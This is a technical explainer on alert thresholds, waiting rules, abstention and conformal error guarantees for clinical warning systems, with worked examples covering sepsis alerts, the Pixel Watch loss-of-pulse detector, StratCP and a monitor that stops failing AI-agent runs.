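The rule gives staff about two hours' less notice, and Gupta and colleagues cite estimates that each hour of delayed treatment raises mortality by 4% to 8%. They suggest that staff watch the patient more closely after a warning and begin treatment after an alert, which would recover some of that time. Raising the 50% cut-off would also increase specificity but reduce sensitivity, so a hospital should compare the two approaches on its own records.

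Separate on and off thresholds (hysteresis) prevent an alarm from restarting whenever a score wavers around the cut-off. Suppose the agent pages at 20% and a patient's hourly scores are 21%, 18%, 22%, 17% and 21%. The team gets three pages with a single cut-off, but only one if the alarm resets only below 10%. *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026) applies this idea to low blood pressure during surgery, with the off-threshold at half the on-threshold.

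A silent period, or refractory period, blocks further alerts for a fixed time after each one. In one group of patients in *From Prediction to Practice* (2026), a study of low blood glucose forecasts, lengthening this period from 15 to 60 minutes cut false alarms from 3.4 to 1.3 a day. The model in *P-WIN deployment* scores children in intensive care every 30 minutes but issues no further alerts for 12 hours after an alert.

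Long silent periods after an alert can hide later, more important ones. When *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated muting for the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. According to the study, this is probably because patients who later develop sepsis often have early false alerts, which then block the useful ones. An agent with a belief state can avoid much of this problem by staying silent only while its belief is close to what it was when it last paged. If it paged at 9% and the belief climbs to 34%, it should page again.

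### How long to wait

Someone has to choose the counts and times in these rules. Statistical methods can derive the waiting time from the errors or costs the hospital will accept.

In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed a test for evidence that arrives piece by piece. It multiplies the likelihood ratios together and stops when the product reaches an upper or lower limit. For the ward agent's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95%, the approximate limits are 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 for paging and 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21 for dismissing the case. Two signals with a ratio of 5 each give a product of 25, so the agent pages after the second. For a patient who starts at 2%, the limits correspond to beliefs of about 25% and 0.4%.

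Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. The proof assumes that observations are independent and that the condition stays the same throughout the test, so it applies poorly to a patient who may deteriorate between observations.

In the 1960s, Albert Shiryaev studied how to detect a change that happens at an unknown time. An alarm before the change carries a penalty, and so does each hour of delay after it. If the chance of a change is the same every hour, the best rule is to track the probability that it has already happened and act as soon as this probability passes a fixed threshold. The threshold rises with the penalty for false alarms and falls with the penalty for delay. The hidden Markov filter calculates this probability if we set the chance of recovery to zero.

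Another way to decide whether to wait is to calculate the value of information, which is how much an observation is expected to reduce the cost of the decision. For a recheck that is right nine times in ten, at the ward's usual costs, the values are:

| Belief | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost after a recheck | Value of the recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.38 (silence) | 0.14 | 0.24 |
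| 9% | 0.91 (page) | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| 34% | 0.66 (page) | 0.66 | 0 |

If a recheck carries a loss of 0.3, it is worthwhile only for the patient at 9%. At 34% it has no value, because the agent would page whatever the nurse found. Even a reassuring result would lower the belief only to 5.4%, which is still above the 5% action threshold.

This calculation covers only one step. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, covers a sequence of decisions in which the agent never sees the true state. It specifies how the state changes after each action, what the agent is likely to observe, and the reward for each action in each state. Chattopadhayay and Halder explain that the agent needs only its current belief, not the full history, to choose the best action. Finding the best policy exactly is practical only for small problems, so most systems use approximations.

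### Tests of belief-based agents

A digital twin is a computer model of a machine, updated with data from the machine as it runs. In *Optimal Sequential Decision-Making for Error Propagation Mitigation in Digital Twins*, Najafi and Mirzaei (2026) simulated a twin that could be working normally or have one of three faults. A classifier recognized two of the faults 80% and 99.6% of the time. It recognized the third, a noisy sensor, only 21% of the time and otherwise labeled it normal. The agent could do nothing or choose one of five repairs, and it lost reward for repairs that didn't match the fault.

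| Policy | Share of time with the wrong action | Share of time working normally | Delay in treating a noisy sensor | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true state | 0% | 99.5% | 0.02 s | 99.4 |
| Updates a belief (POMDP) | 8.7% | 94.0% | 0.34 s | 93.9 |
| Waits for two matching labels in a row | 21.4% | 87.2% | 0.58 s | 81.6 |
| Ranks repairs using a running average of labels | 63.7% | 81.2% | 1.04 s | 72.9 |

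The belief-based policy was more accurate and faster than the persistence rule. It could act immediately on a reliable label and wait for more evidence after an unreliable one, while the persistence rule treated all fault labels alike.

Najafi and Mirzaei conclude that better planning is worth about four times as much as a perfect classifier. Their baseline is the ranking policy, a weak competitor that had to choose a repair unless its average strongly favored "normal". The belief-based policy earned 12.3 more points of reward than the persistence rule, and a perfect classifier would add another 5.5, so by that comparison planning was worth about twice as much. The belief-based policy was also given the same probabilities that generated the simulation, which no hospital would have.

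When the machine's state was uncertain, this policy usually did nothing. That was reasonable because the machine was normal most of the time, and overlooking a noisy sensor was about as bad as making an unnecessary repair. On a ward where a missed patient is 19 times as bad as a false page, the same method would often recommend a recheck or a page.

The Belief-State Engine of Chattopadhayay and Halder gives a language model a belief calculated by a separate program. They tested it on a standard puzzle with a tiger behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. After one reading, opening the indicated door has an expected reward of −6.5. After two matching readings, the belief that the indicated door is safe is 97% and the expected reward is 6.7, so listening again is better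 than opening a door after one reading.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, opened a door immediately in all 40 games when it saw only the latest reading, and chose correctly in 32. It did the same when it kept a written summary of its own beliefs. When it was given the calculated probabilities, it listened an average of 1.45 more times and chose correctly in 38 games. But when Chattopadhayay and Halder reran the same setup, the model succeeded in only 21 of 25 games, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Removing the correction step left the belief at 50%, and the model was still listening when time ran out in 23 of 25 games.

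They also tried a simulated attack on a network of six machines, which has 64 possible states. Using the calculated belief did not clearly increase reward there. Neither task tested the prediction step properly, because the tiger does not move while the agent listens and the simulated machines never changed state.

### Google's loss-of-pulse detection

A smartwatch feature from Google shows how a sequence of checks works when the condition is extremely rare. It is meant for people whose heart stops when nobody is there to call for help. Shah and Sunshine (2025), in *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3*, describe three sensor gates, all of which must be passed:

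1. The pulse signal from the watch's green light drops suddenly while the wearer is still.
2. A machine-learning model estimates a high enough probability that the pulse has stopped.
3. Extra lights and sensors fail to find even a weak pulse.

The watch then checks twice for a response from the wearer. According to Google's user manual *Loss of Pulse Detection* (2025), it first vibrates for 15 seconds, and the wearer can dismiss the alert by tapping or moving. It then sounds a loud alarm during a 20-second countdown, which the wearer can cancel only by tapping. If the wearer still doesn't respond, the watch calls emergency services.

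This order saves power because the first gate uses sensors that are usually already on, so the watch rarely has to turn on the others. The check-ins add evidence from a different source, since a person without a pulse can't tap a button. Similarly, when the sepsis system COMPOSER-LLM produces an uncertain score, it does a second check using the patient's notes.

*Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports one unintended emergency call in 21.67 user-years across two studies. Sensitivity was 67.23% (95% confidence interval 64.32% to 70.05%) in volunteers whose wrist pulse the researchers stopped by cutting off blood flow to the arm. Requiring a case to pass every gate reduces sensitivity somewhat. If three independent gates each passed 88% of true cases, only 68% would pass all three.

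In one of the studies, wearers cleared 15 of 16 check-ins. Hup, Bouchnaf and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of a grace period on false alarm rates*, reported 1.43 false alarms per user-year before any check-in, based on 31 alarms. Only one of the 31 led to a call, so the check-ins removed about 97% of the false alarms.

### A million wearers

At one unintended call per 21.67 user-years, a million people wearing the watch all year would generate about 46,000 unintended calls, or 126 a day. This estimate is based on a single call, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1,200 to 257,000 calls a year, or 3 to 700 a day. The user manual gives a rate of one false call in 7.75 user-years, apparently the same call counted over the user-years of one study. Using that rate would raise the estimate to 129,000 calls a year.

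Figures from actual use are more encouraging. The FDA's clearance summary (2025) reports one call per 75 person-years, with users dismissing more than 98% of notifications. At that rate, a million wearers would generate about 13,000 calls a year, some of which might be for real emergencies. The summary doesn't state how many calls the rate is based on.

Nearly all the calls would still be false. Shah and Sunshine say it would take millions of person-years to record hundreds of these events, which suggests very roughly 100 a year among a million wearers. At 67% sensitivity, the watch would detect about 67 of them, or one for every 200 to 700 unintended calls.

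They also report that in the Seattle area, 20% of people survive a witnessed cardiac arrest, compared with 4% for an unwitnessed one. If detection by a watch improved survival by the same amount, it would save about 11 lives a year, with roughly 1,200 to 4,300 unintended calls for each life saved. The true benefit is likely to be smaller, because a watch can call an ambulance but can't start chest compressions.

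Sensitivity is also uncertain, with the FDA summary giving 69.3% in one study and 64.5% after adjusting for performance in simulated collapses. A stopped pulse in one arm is only a stand-in for cardiac arrest. *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch* notes that developers have validated such algorithms mainly on simulated or medically induced arrests, and describes what may be the first detailed record of a naturally occurring one.

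### Whether the check-in is too long

Hup and colleagues argue that Google should shorten the 35-second wait. They gave 26 people watches that sounded or vibrated at random times during one day. With vibration, wearers canceled 98.3% of alarms within 10 seconds and 99.6% within 20. They estimate that each additional 10 seconds of waiting lowers the chance of survival by about 1% in relative terms.

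Their participants were awake, expected the alarms and could earn a bonus for responding quickly. In everyday use, false alarms may come when people are less able to respond. Google warns that they can occur when someone sleeps on an arm, or takes the watch off without the watch detecting it. In both situations, the cause of the false alarm also makes a response less likely, so the alarm and the lack of response are not independent evidence.

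In Google's data, wearers canceled 90% of the 31 alarms within 15 seconds and 97% within 35. Ending the wait at 15 seconds would have led to about three calls instead of one. For a million wearers, the shorter wait would add about 90,000 calls a year and bring a 2% relative improvement in survival among the 67 people detected, which is less than one life saved. Based on these small numbers, the longer wait looks justified.

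A check-in can also make it practical to use a more sensitive detector. Hup and colleagues cite two other algorithms with sensitivities of 90% and 98% that would produce 511 and 526 false alarms per user-year. They calculate that a 20-second check-in would reduce each to about two calls, which they suspect is still too many. Google's detector starts from a far lower rate, so Google could allow somewhat more false alarms to catch some of the third of cases it misses. But wearers would have to answer more check-ins and might turn the feature off if it interrupted them too often.

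## Choosing the cut-off and guaranteeing its error rate

A ward team deciding when to page has to pick a cut-off from records of past cases, as Google would to loosen its detector. A cut-off that did well on those records may do worse on new patients, because some of its performance was luck. The team needs to see how each possible cut-off performs on the records, and then work out how much of that performance it can rely on with new patients.

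### The risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the cut-off moves. Suppose a classifier reads ten scans and gets three wrong, and two uncertainty scores rank its answers from most to least confident. Score A puts the wrong answers in 1st, 9th and 10th place, while score B puts them in 4th, 5th and 6th.

| Coverage | Errors accepted, A | Selective risk, A | Errors accepted, B | Selective risk, B |
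|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 30% | 1 | 33% | 0 | 0% |
| 40% | 1 | 25% | 1 | 25% |
| 50% | 1 | 20% | 2 | 40% |
| 60% | 1 | 17% | 3 | 50% |
| 70% | 1 | 14% | 3 | 43% |
| 80% | 1 | 13% | 3 | 38% |
| 90% | 2 | 22% | 3 | 33% |
| 100% | 3 | 30% | 3 | 30% |

The area under the curve, or AURC, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. It is 0.32 for A and 0.26 for B, and lower is better. But A ranks the answers better. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, A ranks the right one higher 67% of the time and B only 43%. A has the worse AURC because of one confident error, which is the only accepted answer in the top row and one of two in the next.

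Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, criticize AURC for giving such errors too much weight. They propose a generalized risk, which divides the accepted errors by all cases, including the deferred ones. A's confident error then counts as 10% in every row. The area under this new curve, AUGRC, is the average share of all cases that end as undetected errors, and it is 0.13 for A and 0.18 for B. For large samples,

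AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

where a is the classifier's accuracy and AUROC_f is the chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one. An improvement in either always lowers AUGRC, which is not true of AURC.

The choice of measure can affect which confidence scores rank highest. Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six image datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. On one dataset, the entropy from Monte Carlo dropout did better on AURC than a rival with higher accuracy and better ranking. A few confident errors on ambiguous or mislabeled images caused this.

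Either area can help a hospital choose a score, but the hospital will use only one cut-off. If staff can review two of every ten scans, only the 80% row matters, where A lets through one error and B lets through three. If the system may answer only the three easiest scans, B is the better choice.

### When deferral hides the positives

Both areas usually count every error equally, and *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes that accuracy often fails as a measure when one class is much larger than the other. Over ten days, for example, the ward classifier covers 10,000 patient-days, 200 of which end in deterioration. The label it rates more likely is right 98.7% of the time, but always predicting no deterioration would be right 98% of the time.

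An entropy gate defers the 650 patient-days with the highest entropy and accepts the label "stable" for the rest. A paging gate pages at a predicted risk of 90%, defers at 8% and 40%, and takes no action at 1%.

| | Paged | Silent | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy gate, deteriorated | 0 | 40 | 160 |
| Entropy gate, stable | 0 | 9,310 | 490 |
| Paging gate, deteriorated | 86 | 40 | 74 |
| Paging gate, stable | 14 | 9,310 | 476 |

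The entropy gate is right on 99.6% of the cases it accepts, and the paging gate on 99.4%. But the entropy gate never pages anyone. It defers 80% of the deteriorating patients and misses the other 20%. If nurses fail to reach one in ten deferred patients, the entropy gate misses another 16 deteriorating patients, and the paging gate misses about seven more.

Reports of selective risk should therefore include these six counts. They show what share of all deteriorating patients the gate paged for, missed or passed to staff, and how many stable patients it sent to staff.

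### A bound on selective risk

Choosing the loosest cut-off with an error rate of 5% or less on held-out cases does not reliably hold the true error rate to 5%. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) simulated this method with 200 held-out cases per trial, and the true error rate exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of trials. An observed error rate is often below the true one by chance, and searching for the loosest cut-off that passes tends to select cut-offs where this has happened.

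Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, replace the observed rate with an upper bound on the true one. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Collect m labeled cases that played no part in training, and rank them by the classifier's confidence.
2. Choose the highest acceptable error rate, and the acceptable chance δ that the guarantee is wrong (0.05 for 95% confidence).
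3. Try a cut-off in the middle of the ranking. Count the accepted cases n and the errors e among them.
4. Calculate the upper bound b on the true error rate.
5. If b is below the acceptable rate, try a looser cut-off, and otherwise a stricter one. Halve the remaining range each time, for k steps in total, where k is log₂ m rounded up.
6. Keep the loosest cut-off that passed.

The bound b is the error rate at which e or fewer errors in n cases would be just improbable enough:

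Sum over j from 0 to e of [n! / (j! (n − j)!)] × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ / k

Dividing δ by k corrects for having tried k cut-offs. If the team fixes one cut-off in advance, k is 1, and with no errors the equation simplifies to (1 − b)^n = δ. For 300 accepted cases without an error at 95% confidence, b is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. If the team searches through nine cut-offs instead, the bound rises to about 1.7%. With a fixed cut-off and one error in the 300 cases, the bound is about 1.6%, and the team would need roughly 470 cases with only that one error to bring it back to 1%.

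The same equation gives a bound on sensitivity if the team counts only patients who deteriorated. If the gate catches 59 out of 59 such patients, the team can claim a sensitivity of at least 95% with 95% confidence, because a gate with a sensitivity of exactly 95% would catch all 59 only 4.8% of the time (0.95^59 = 0.048). If the gate misses one patient, the team needs a total of 93 to make the same claim. The test is demanding, because even a gate with a true sensitivity of 99% would miss at least one of 59 patients 45% of the time.

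On the ward, the team can collect 59 deteriorations in about three days. But the classifier gives a fifth of the patients who deteriorate a risk of 1%, so no cut-off above 1% will reach 95% sensitivity, however much data the team gathers. A guaranteed selective risk of 3% would be easy to obtain but worthless, because an agent that never pages is wrong only 2% of the time. When the condition is rare, the team should bound missed detections and false triggers separately.

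The procedure can work well when all errors are equally bad. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, Geifman and El-Yaniv started with a network that was right about 93.5% of the time. They set a target error rate of 1% with 99.9% confidence and used about 5,000 labeled images to choose the cut-off. The classifier then answered 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, which is harder, when the classifier answered 60% of the images, 10% of its answers were wrong if the images were ranked by maximum probability, and more than 20% were wrong if they were ranked by the variance from Monte Carlo dropout.

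The exact binomial formula is worth using when samples are small. In the 2026 simulation, it always kept the error rate within the limit. When the base rate and error limit were both 10%, it let the classifier answer 54.5% of cases on average. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler and looser bound, also kept the error rate within the limit, but it allowed no answers in eight of nine settings.

### Conformal prediction

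Conformal prediction returns a prediction set, a list of possible labels built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. Suppose a hospital has 99 labeled cases and wants the list to contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time. For each case, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the true diagnosis, so a higher score means a worse prediction. It then takes the 90th lowest score as the cut-off. If that score is 0.7, the list for a new patient contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. For a patient with 60% for pneumonia, 35% for heart failure and 5% for a clot, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure.

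The guarantee holds however good or bad the classifier is, though a poor one produces longer lists. If the new patient is like the other 99, the new patient's score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. *Disease phenotype prediction in multiple sclerosis* explains that when there are two possible labels, a patient may get one, both or neither. An agent can act when a patient gets a single label and defer the other cases. The sepsis system COMPOSER similarly uses conformal prediction to set aside unfamiliar patients.

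This guarantee alone is not enough for a gate. On the ward, a list that always reads "stable" contains the true label 98% of the time but is wrong for every deteriorating patient. Calibrating each label separately fixes this if there are enough deteriorating patients to calibrate on.

The error rate among patients the agent chooses to act on can also be much higher than the average. In an example in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022), the lists contained the true label 90% of the time, yet about 80% of the cases with the single label "positive" were negative. About nine in ten lists contained both labels and so could not be wrong. Nearly all the permitted errors therefore fell on the few cases with a single label, which seemed clear enough to act on.

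Conformal risk control extends the method to other kinds of error, such as the share of deteriorating patients the gate misses. The loss must never increase as the gate becomes more inclusive. For a limit of 5% on missed detections, the team takes the highest cut-off for which

(misses + 1) / (deteriorating patients + 1) ≤ 0.05

Conformal risk control can support a 5% limit on the miss rate with 19 deteriorating patients and no misses, whereas the binomial bound needs 59. With 200 patients, conformal risk control permits nine misses and the binomial bound four. Conformal risk control is less strict because it keeps the miss rate at 5% or below only on average over all the calibration samples a hospital might have drawn, so a hospital with an unlucky sample can end up well above it. With the binomial bound, the miss rate exceeds 5% at no more than one hospital in twenty. A single hospital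 that will use its cut-off for years therefore has good reason to prefer the binomial bound.

### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of cut-off as a series of statistical tests. For each candidate cut-off, the null hypothesis is that its true error rate is above the limit. The p-value is the probability of seeing the observed number of errors or fewer if the true rate were exactly at the limit. A cut-off passes if its p-value is small enough.

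Testing many cut-offs would normally require a stricter standard for each. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this by fixing the order of the tests before looking at the calibration data, usually from the strictest cut-off to the loosest, and stopping at the first failure. Every test can then use the full δ, so 300 accepted cases without an error again support a bound of 1%. The first cut-off must still accept enough cases to pass. At a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, any cut-off that accepts fewer than 299 cases fails even without an error, which ends the search.

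The method also handles several limits at once by judging each candidate cut-off on its largest p-value. A ward could require that the gate miss at most 20% of deteriorating patients and that at most 80% of its pages be false. If no cut-off satisfies both limits, the method returns nothing, and the hospital needs a better classifier or looser limits.

On CIFAR-10, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 8,000 calibration images to enforce two error limits together. A filter for unfamiliar images could wrongly reject at most 5% of familiar ones, and the prediction sets for the images it accepted could omit the true label at most 1% of the time. The filter rejected more than 99% of images from a different collection. The guarantee allowed a 10% chance of breaking a limit, and a limit was broken in 10% of trials, the most the guarantee allowed.

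### Acting on some patients and deferring the others

StratCP, a method by Jin, Moon and Zitnik, gives separate guarantees for patients the system acts on and patients it defers. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* (2026) describes it as a layer added on top of an existing model without retraining.

StratCP limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of wrong calls among the patients acted on. Suppose a cut-off would have given 4 of 999 calibration patients a wrong call. The method adds one to both counts for safety, giving 5 in 1,000, or at most 0.5 expected wrong calls among 100 new patients. If ten of the 100 pass the cut-off, the estimated false discovery rate is 5%. If only five pass, it is 10%, and the cut-off has to rise.

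The deferred patients are harder cases than average, so ordinary prediction sets would contain their true diagnosis too rarely. StratCP therefore builds the sets using only calibration patients whom the same rule would have deferred. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) developed this approach for cases that pass a selection rule and found that it met its target rate in every drug-property test it ran. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) seeks a separate guarantee for each action an agent can take. StratCP can also favor sets of diagnoses that make clinical sense together, such as neighboring stages of diabetic eye disease.

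Jin, Moon and Zitnik tested StratCP on retinal images and on slides of brain tumor tissue, with a 5% limit on errors. Across 39 eye conditions, StratCP acted on an average of 119 patients and was wrong for 4.8% of them. Acting whenever standard conformal prediction gave a single label also stayed within the limit, with 4.0% wrong, but covered only 98 patients.

The brain tumor results show more clearly why the guarantee has to apply to the patients acted on. For mutations in the IDH gene, which help to classify these tumors, 4.6% of StratCP's positive predictions were wrong, compared with 9.6% for standard conformal prediction. In another test, 95.4% of the patients StratCP selected as likely to survive at least 18 months did so, compared with 77.7% when the researchers used the model's top prediction alone. StratCP selected about 37 patients in that test, and standard conformal prediction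 selected about two.

A confident classification from the slide alone can make further molecular testing of a patient's sample unnecessary. In *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, Jin, Moon and Zitnik estimate that this would save 8.7 laboratory days and $1,650 per case for the most common aggressive type, and $12.5 million a year in the United States. Those figures imply about 7,600 cases a year, so if 5% of the classifications were wrong, about 380 patients a year would get a wrong diagnosis, or one for every $33,000 saved. Whether this is acceptable depends on how the wrong diagnosis affects their treatment. The projections are based on existing images, and prospective trials have not yet been done.

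A conference paper also titled *Act or Defer* applies StratCP to models that use health records to predict outcomes such as pancreatic cancer and length of stay. It reports that both guarantees held and that the gains were largest for rarer and more serious outcomes.

An error limit still needs to reflect how harmful each kind of error is. Because the ward's action threshold is 5%, a false discovery rate (the share of pages that are false) far above 5% can be acceptable. Even among patients the ward classifier scores at 90%, 14% of pages are false, so limiting the false discovery rate to 5% would normally leave the agent sending no pages.

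The ward agent also gets its scores one at a time, whereas the calculation above compares patients in a batch. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) reports that popular methods for continuously adjusting prediction sets can fail to control the error rate if the system acts only at selected moments, and proposes methods that control errors at those moments.

### Learn then Bet

Some gates monitor a running process and determine when to intervene. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors for AI agents that run for hundreds of steps, where a false intervention stops a run that would have succeeded and a missed one lets a failing run continue.

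The method first learns a set of simple rules from finished runs, such as "the agent has repeated an action and the tool has failed". At each step it checks whether any rule fires and updates a running total of evidence:

New evidence = old evidence × exp(λX) / (1 − p + p × exp(λ))

X is 1 if a rule fires and 0 if not, p is a reference rate of firing, and λ controls how much each step changes the evidence. The evidence starts at 1, and the monitor intervenes when it reaches 1/α. In the main experiment, p was 0.78, λ about 0.33 and α 0.01. Each step on which a rule fired raised the evidence by about 6.5%, and each step without one cut it by 23%, so rules had to fire on at least 73 steps before the monitor stopped a run.

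Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance of stopping the next successful run, and another on the chance of failing to stop the next unsuccessful one by a given step. Both limits hold at a confidence level the user chooses, and the same runs can be used for learning the rules and for calibration. Lowering α reduces false interventions but weakens the detection guarantee, which becomes empty as α approaches zero. In their example, the limit on false interventions is 3% with α at 0.01 and 7% at 0.05.

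They tested the monitor on a small coding agent, with 180 runs for learning and 120 for evaluation:

| Evaluation runs | Stopped | Allowed to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Would have failed (98) | 29 | 69 |
| Would have succeeded (22) | 3 | 19 |

The monitor stopped 29.6% of the failing runs and 13.6% of the successful ones, and saved about a third of the computing tokens. That may be acceptable for coding tasks where failures do little harm, but a hospital ward could not accept a monitor that misses 70% of the cases it is meant to catch. Only 22 runs were successful, so the true rate of false interventions could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%.

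The guarantee is similarly loose at this scale because the learning set contained only 34 successful runs. At 90% confidence, and assuming the learned monitor is perfectly stable, the paper's general formula limits false interventions to about 34% of successful runs, plus a term that depends on α. A tight limit would require hundreds of successful runs.

### When the guarantees fail

All these methods assume that the calibration cases and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change any probabilities. Learn then Bet requires this only among successful runs and, separately, among failing runs, but it also requires that changing a few training runs barely changes the monitor. Hourly scores from one patient are too alike to count as separate cases, so 59 high scores during a single deterioration cannot replace scores from 59 patients.

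The assumption can fail at a different hospital without any visible sign. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, tested four conformal methods whose prediction sets should contain the true subtype 95% of the time. On a different group of patients, the sets contained it only 78% to 85% of the time, and correcting for differences between the groups did not close the gap. The best of the four methods gave every patient one label, so it never abstained and nothing in its output showed that 15% of the labels were wrong. *Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) describes a similar failure of conformal risk control in retinal images from three cameras and three populations.

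An agent's own actions can also change the data. If its pages lead to early treatment, some patients who would have deteriorated stay stable, and a team that recalibrates on those records will count those pages as false alarms. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) addresses this kind of feedback by limiting how far a system departs from a policy known to be safe. In tests where a model chose its own training data, the method kept violations at the intended 20%, but those tests did not involve patients.

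Even when the assumption holds, the guaranteed error rate is an average over patients. A gate with 95% sensitivity could catch 98% of patients with a common pattern of deterioration and only 68% of the one in ten with an unusual pattern. An overall error limit can also hide the gap that Lechuga López and colleagues found in intensive care between patients with and without a condition. To support the same claim for each group, the hospital needs 59 deteriorations in that group without a miss. Collecting these cases would take about two months for a group that accounts for 5% of the ward's deteriorations.

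## What abstention has achieved in health care

Few hospitals have tested whether patients fare better when a classifier can decline to answer, and a guaranteed error rate does not show this. Most researchers instead use stored records to measure selective risk, the error rate on the cases the classifier answers. This measure leaves out errors on deferred cases and counts missed cases and false alarms together.

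### Eye photographs, mammograms and chest X-rays

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, trained networks to recognize diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in photographs of the retina. They used Monte Carlo dropout to find the least certain results and referred those images for further inspection. The networks exceeded the sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 80% that Britain's National Health Service recommends for this task, measured on the images that remained after between 0% and 20% were referred, depending on the network and the dataset. The measured sensitivity and specificity don't include any errors that doctors would have made on the referred images.

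In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) counted the clinicians' errors. Their system, CoDoC, works alongside an existing classifier. It learns from past cases that have a classifier score, a clinical opinion and a known diagnosis. It identifies the scores at which clinicians were more reliable than the classifier, and defers new cases with those scores to clinicians. An uncertain case can therefore stay with the classifier if clinicians do no better on similar cases.

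On records from British breast screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than two radiologists with arbitration, missed cancers at the same rate, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it cut false positives by 5% to 15% without missing more cases, but only with three of the five commercial classifiers tested. As in the Dutch mammography study, no radiologist worked under the scheme.

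### Medical text

*Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing which written records a classifier should decline to classify. The largest dataset held 9 million outpatient records from 1.1 million people in a European city, with 363 possible diagnoses. The other two main tasks were predicting death and assigning diagnosis codes from public hospital records.

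The new method, HUQ-2, ranks each case by how unsure the classifier is of its top label and by how far the case lies from the training data. It combines the squares of the two ranks, so it tends to reject early any case that is extreme in either respect. The table gives the best result from each family of methods when the classifier could reject up to half the cases. A score of 0 means the ordering is no better than rejecting cases at random, and 1 means it is perfect.

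| | Death | Outpatient diagnosis | Diagnosis codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.04 |
| HUQ (the earlier version) | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| HUQ-2 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

HUQ-2 came first only for diagnosis codes. The study's most striking gain came from the earlier HUQ, which improved accuracy on the outpatient records by 15% after rejecting 40% of them. Plain entropy scored −0.27 for predicting death, but this is probably a sign error, since entropy and maximum probability rank two-label cases in the same order.

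Vazhentsev and colleagues did not report missed cases and false alarms separately, so their mortality classifier could have abstained on the patients at highest risk, as Lechuga López and colleagues found in intensive care. One of their experiments suggests a similar effect. When the classifier could withhold individual diagnosis codes instead of whole records, accuracy rose steadily as it withheld more. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, improved when the classifier withheld about 10% of codes but then dropped, because it was discarding too many correct positive predictions. Each record had about five of the 50 possible codes, so a classifier that never assigned a code would still be about 90% accurate.

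They also tested five small collections of texts, each from 190 to 557 people, for signs of depression or anxiety. On the one in which 190 people described a picture, maximum probability scored −0.29, so abstaining at random would have worked better.

### Endoscopy images unlike the training data

In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested abstention on images that differed from those used in training. They trained five networks to recognize disease in 837 images of the digestive tract, all of one resolution, and tested them on 5,909 images of other resolutions. The system averaged the five predictions and deferred the images with the highest predictive entropy. When it deferred 75% of the images, accuracy was 85.2% on the rest, compared with 68.3% on the full set.

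The reported percentages imply roughly these numbers of errors (the paper gives two slightly different results for the full set, hence the ranges):

| | All 5,909 images | A random quarter | The 1,477 images kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 42–46% | 42–46% | 61.1% |
| Specificity | 85–87% | 85–87% | 98.5% |
| Diseased images missed | 1,330–1,440 | 330–360 | about 200 |
| False alarms | 430–530 | 110–130 | about 14 |

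Keeping the quarter of images the system was most certain about, rather than a random quarter, removed nearly 90% of the false alarms but only about 40% of the missed disease. About 18% of the roughly 1,140 images that the system kept and called normal showed disease, although Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues conclude that abstention reliably picks out normal images.

If experts read all 4,432 deferred images without a mistake, they and the system together would find about 92% of all diseased images. The experts would read a quarter fewer images, but the system would miss about 200 diseased ones. A stricter cut-off for "normal" than for "diseased" would avoid some of those misses.

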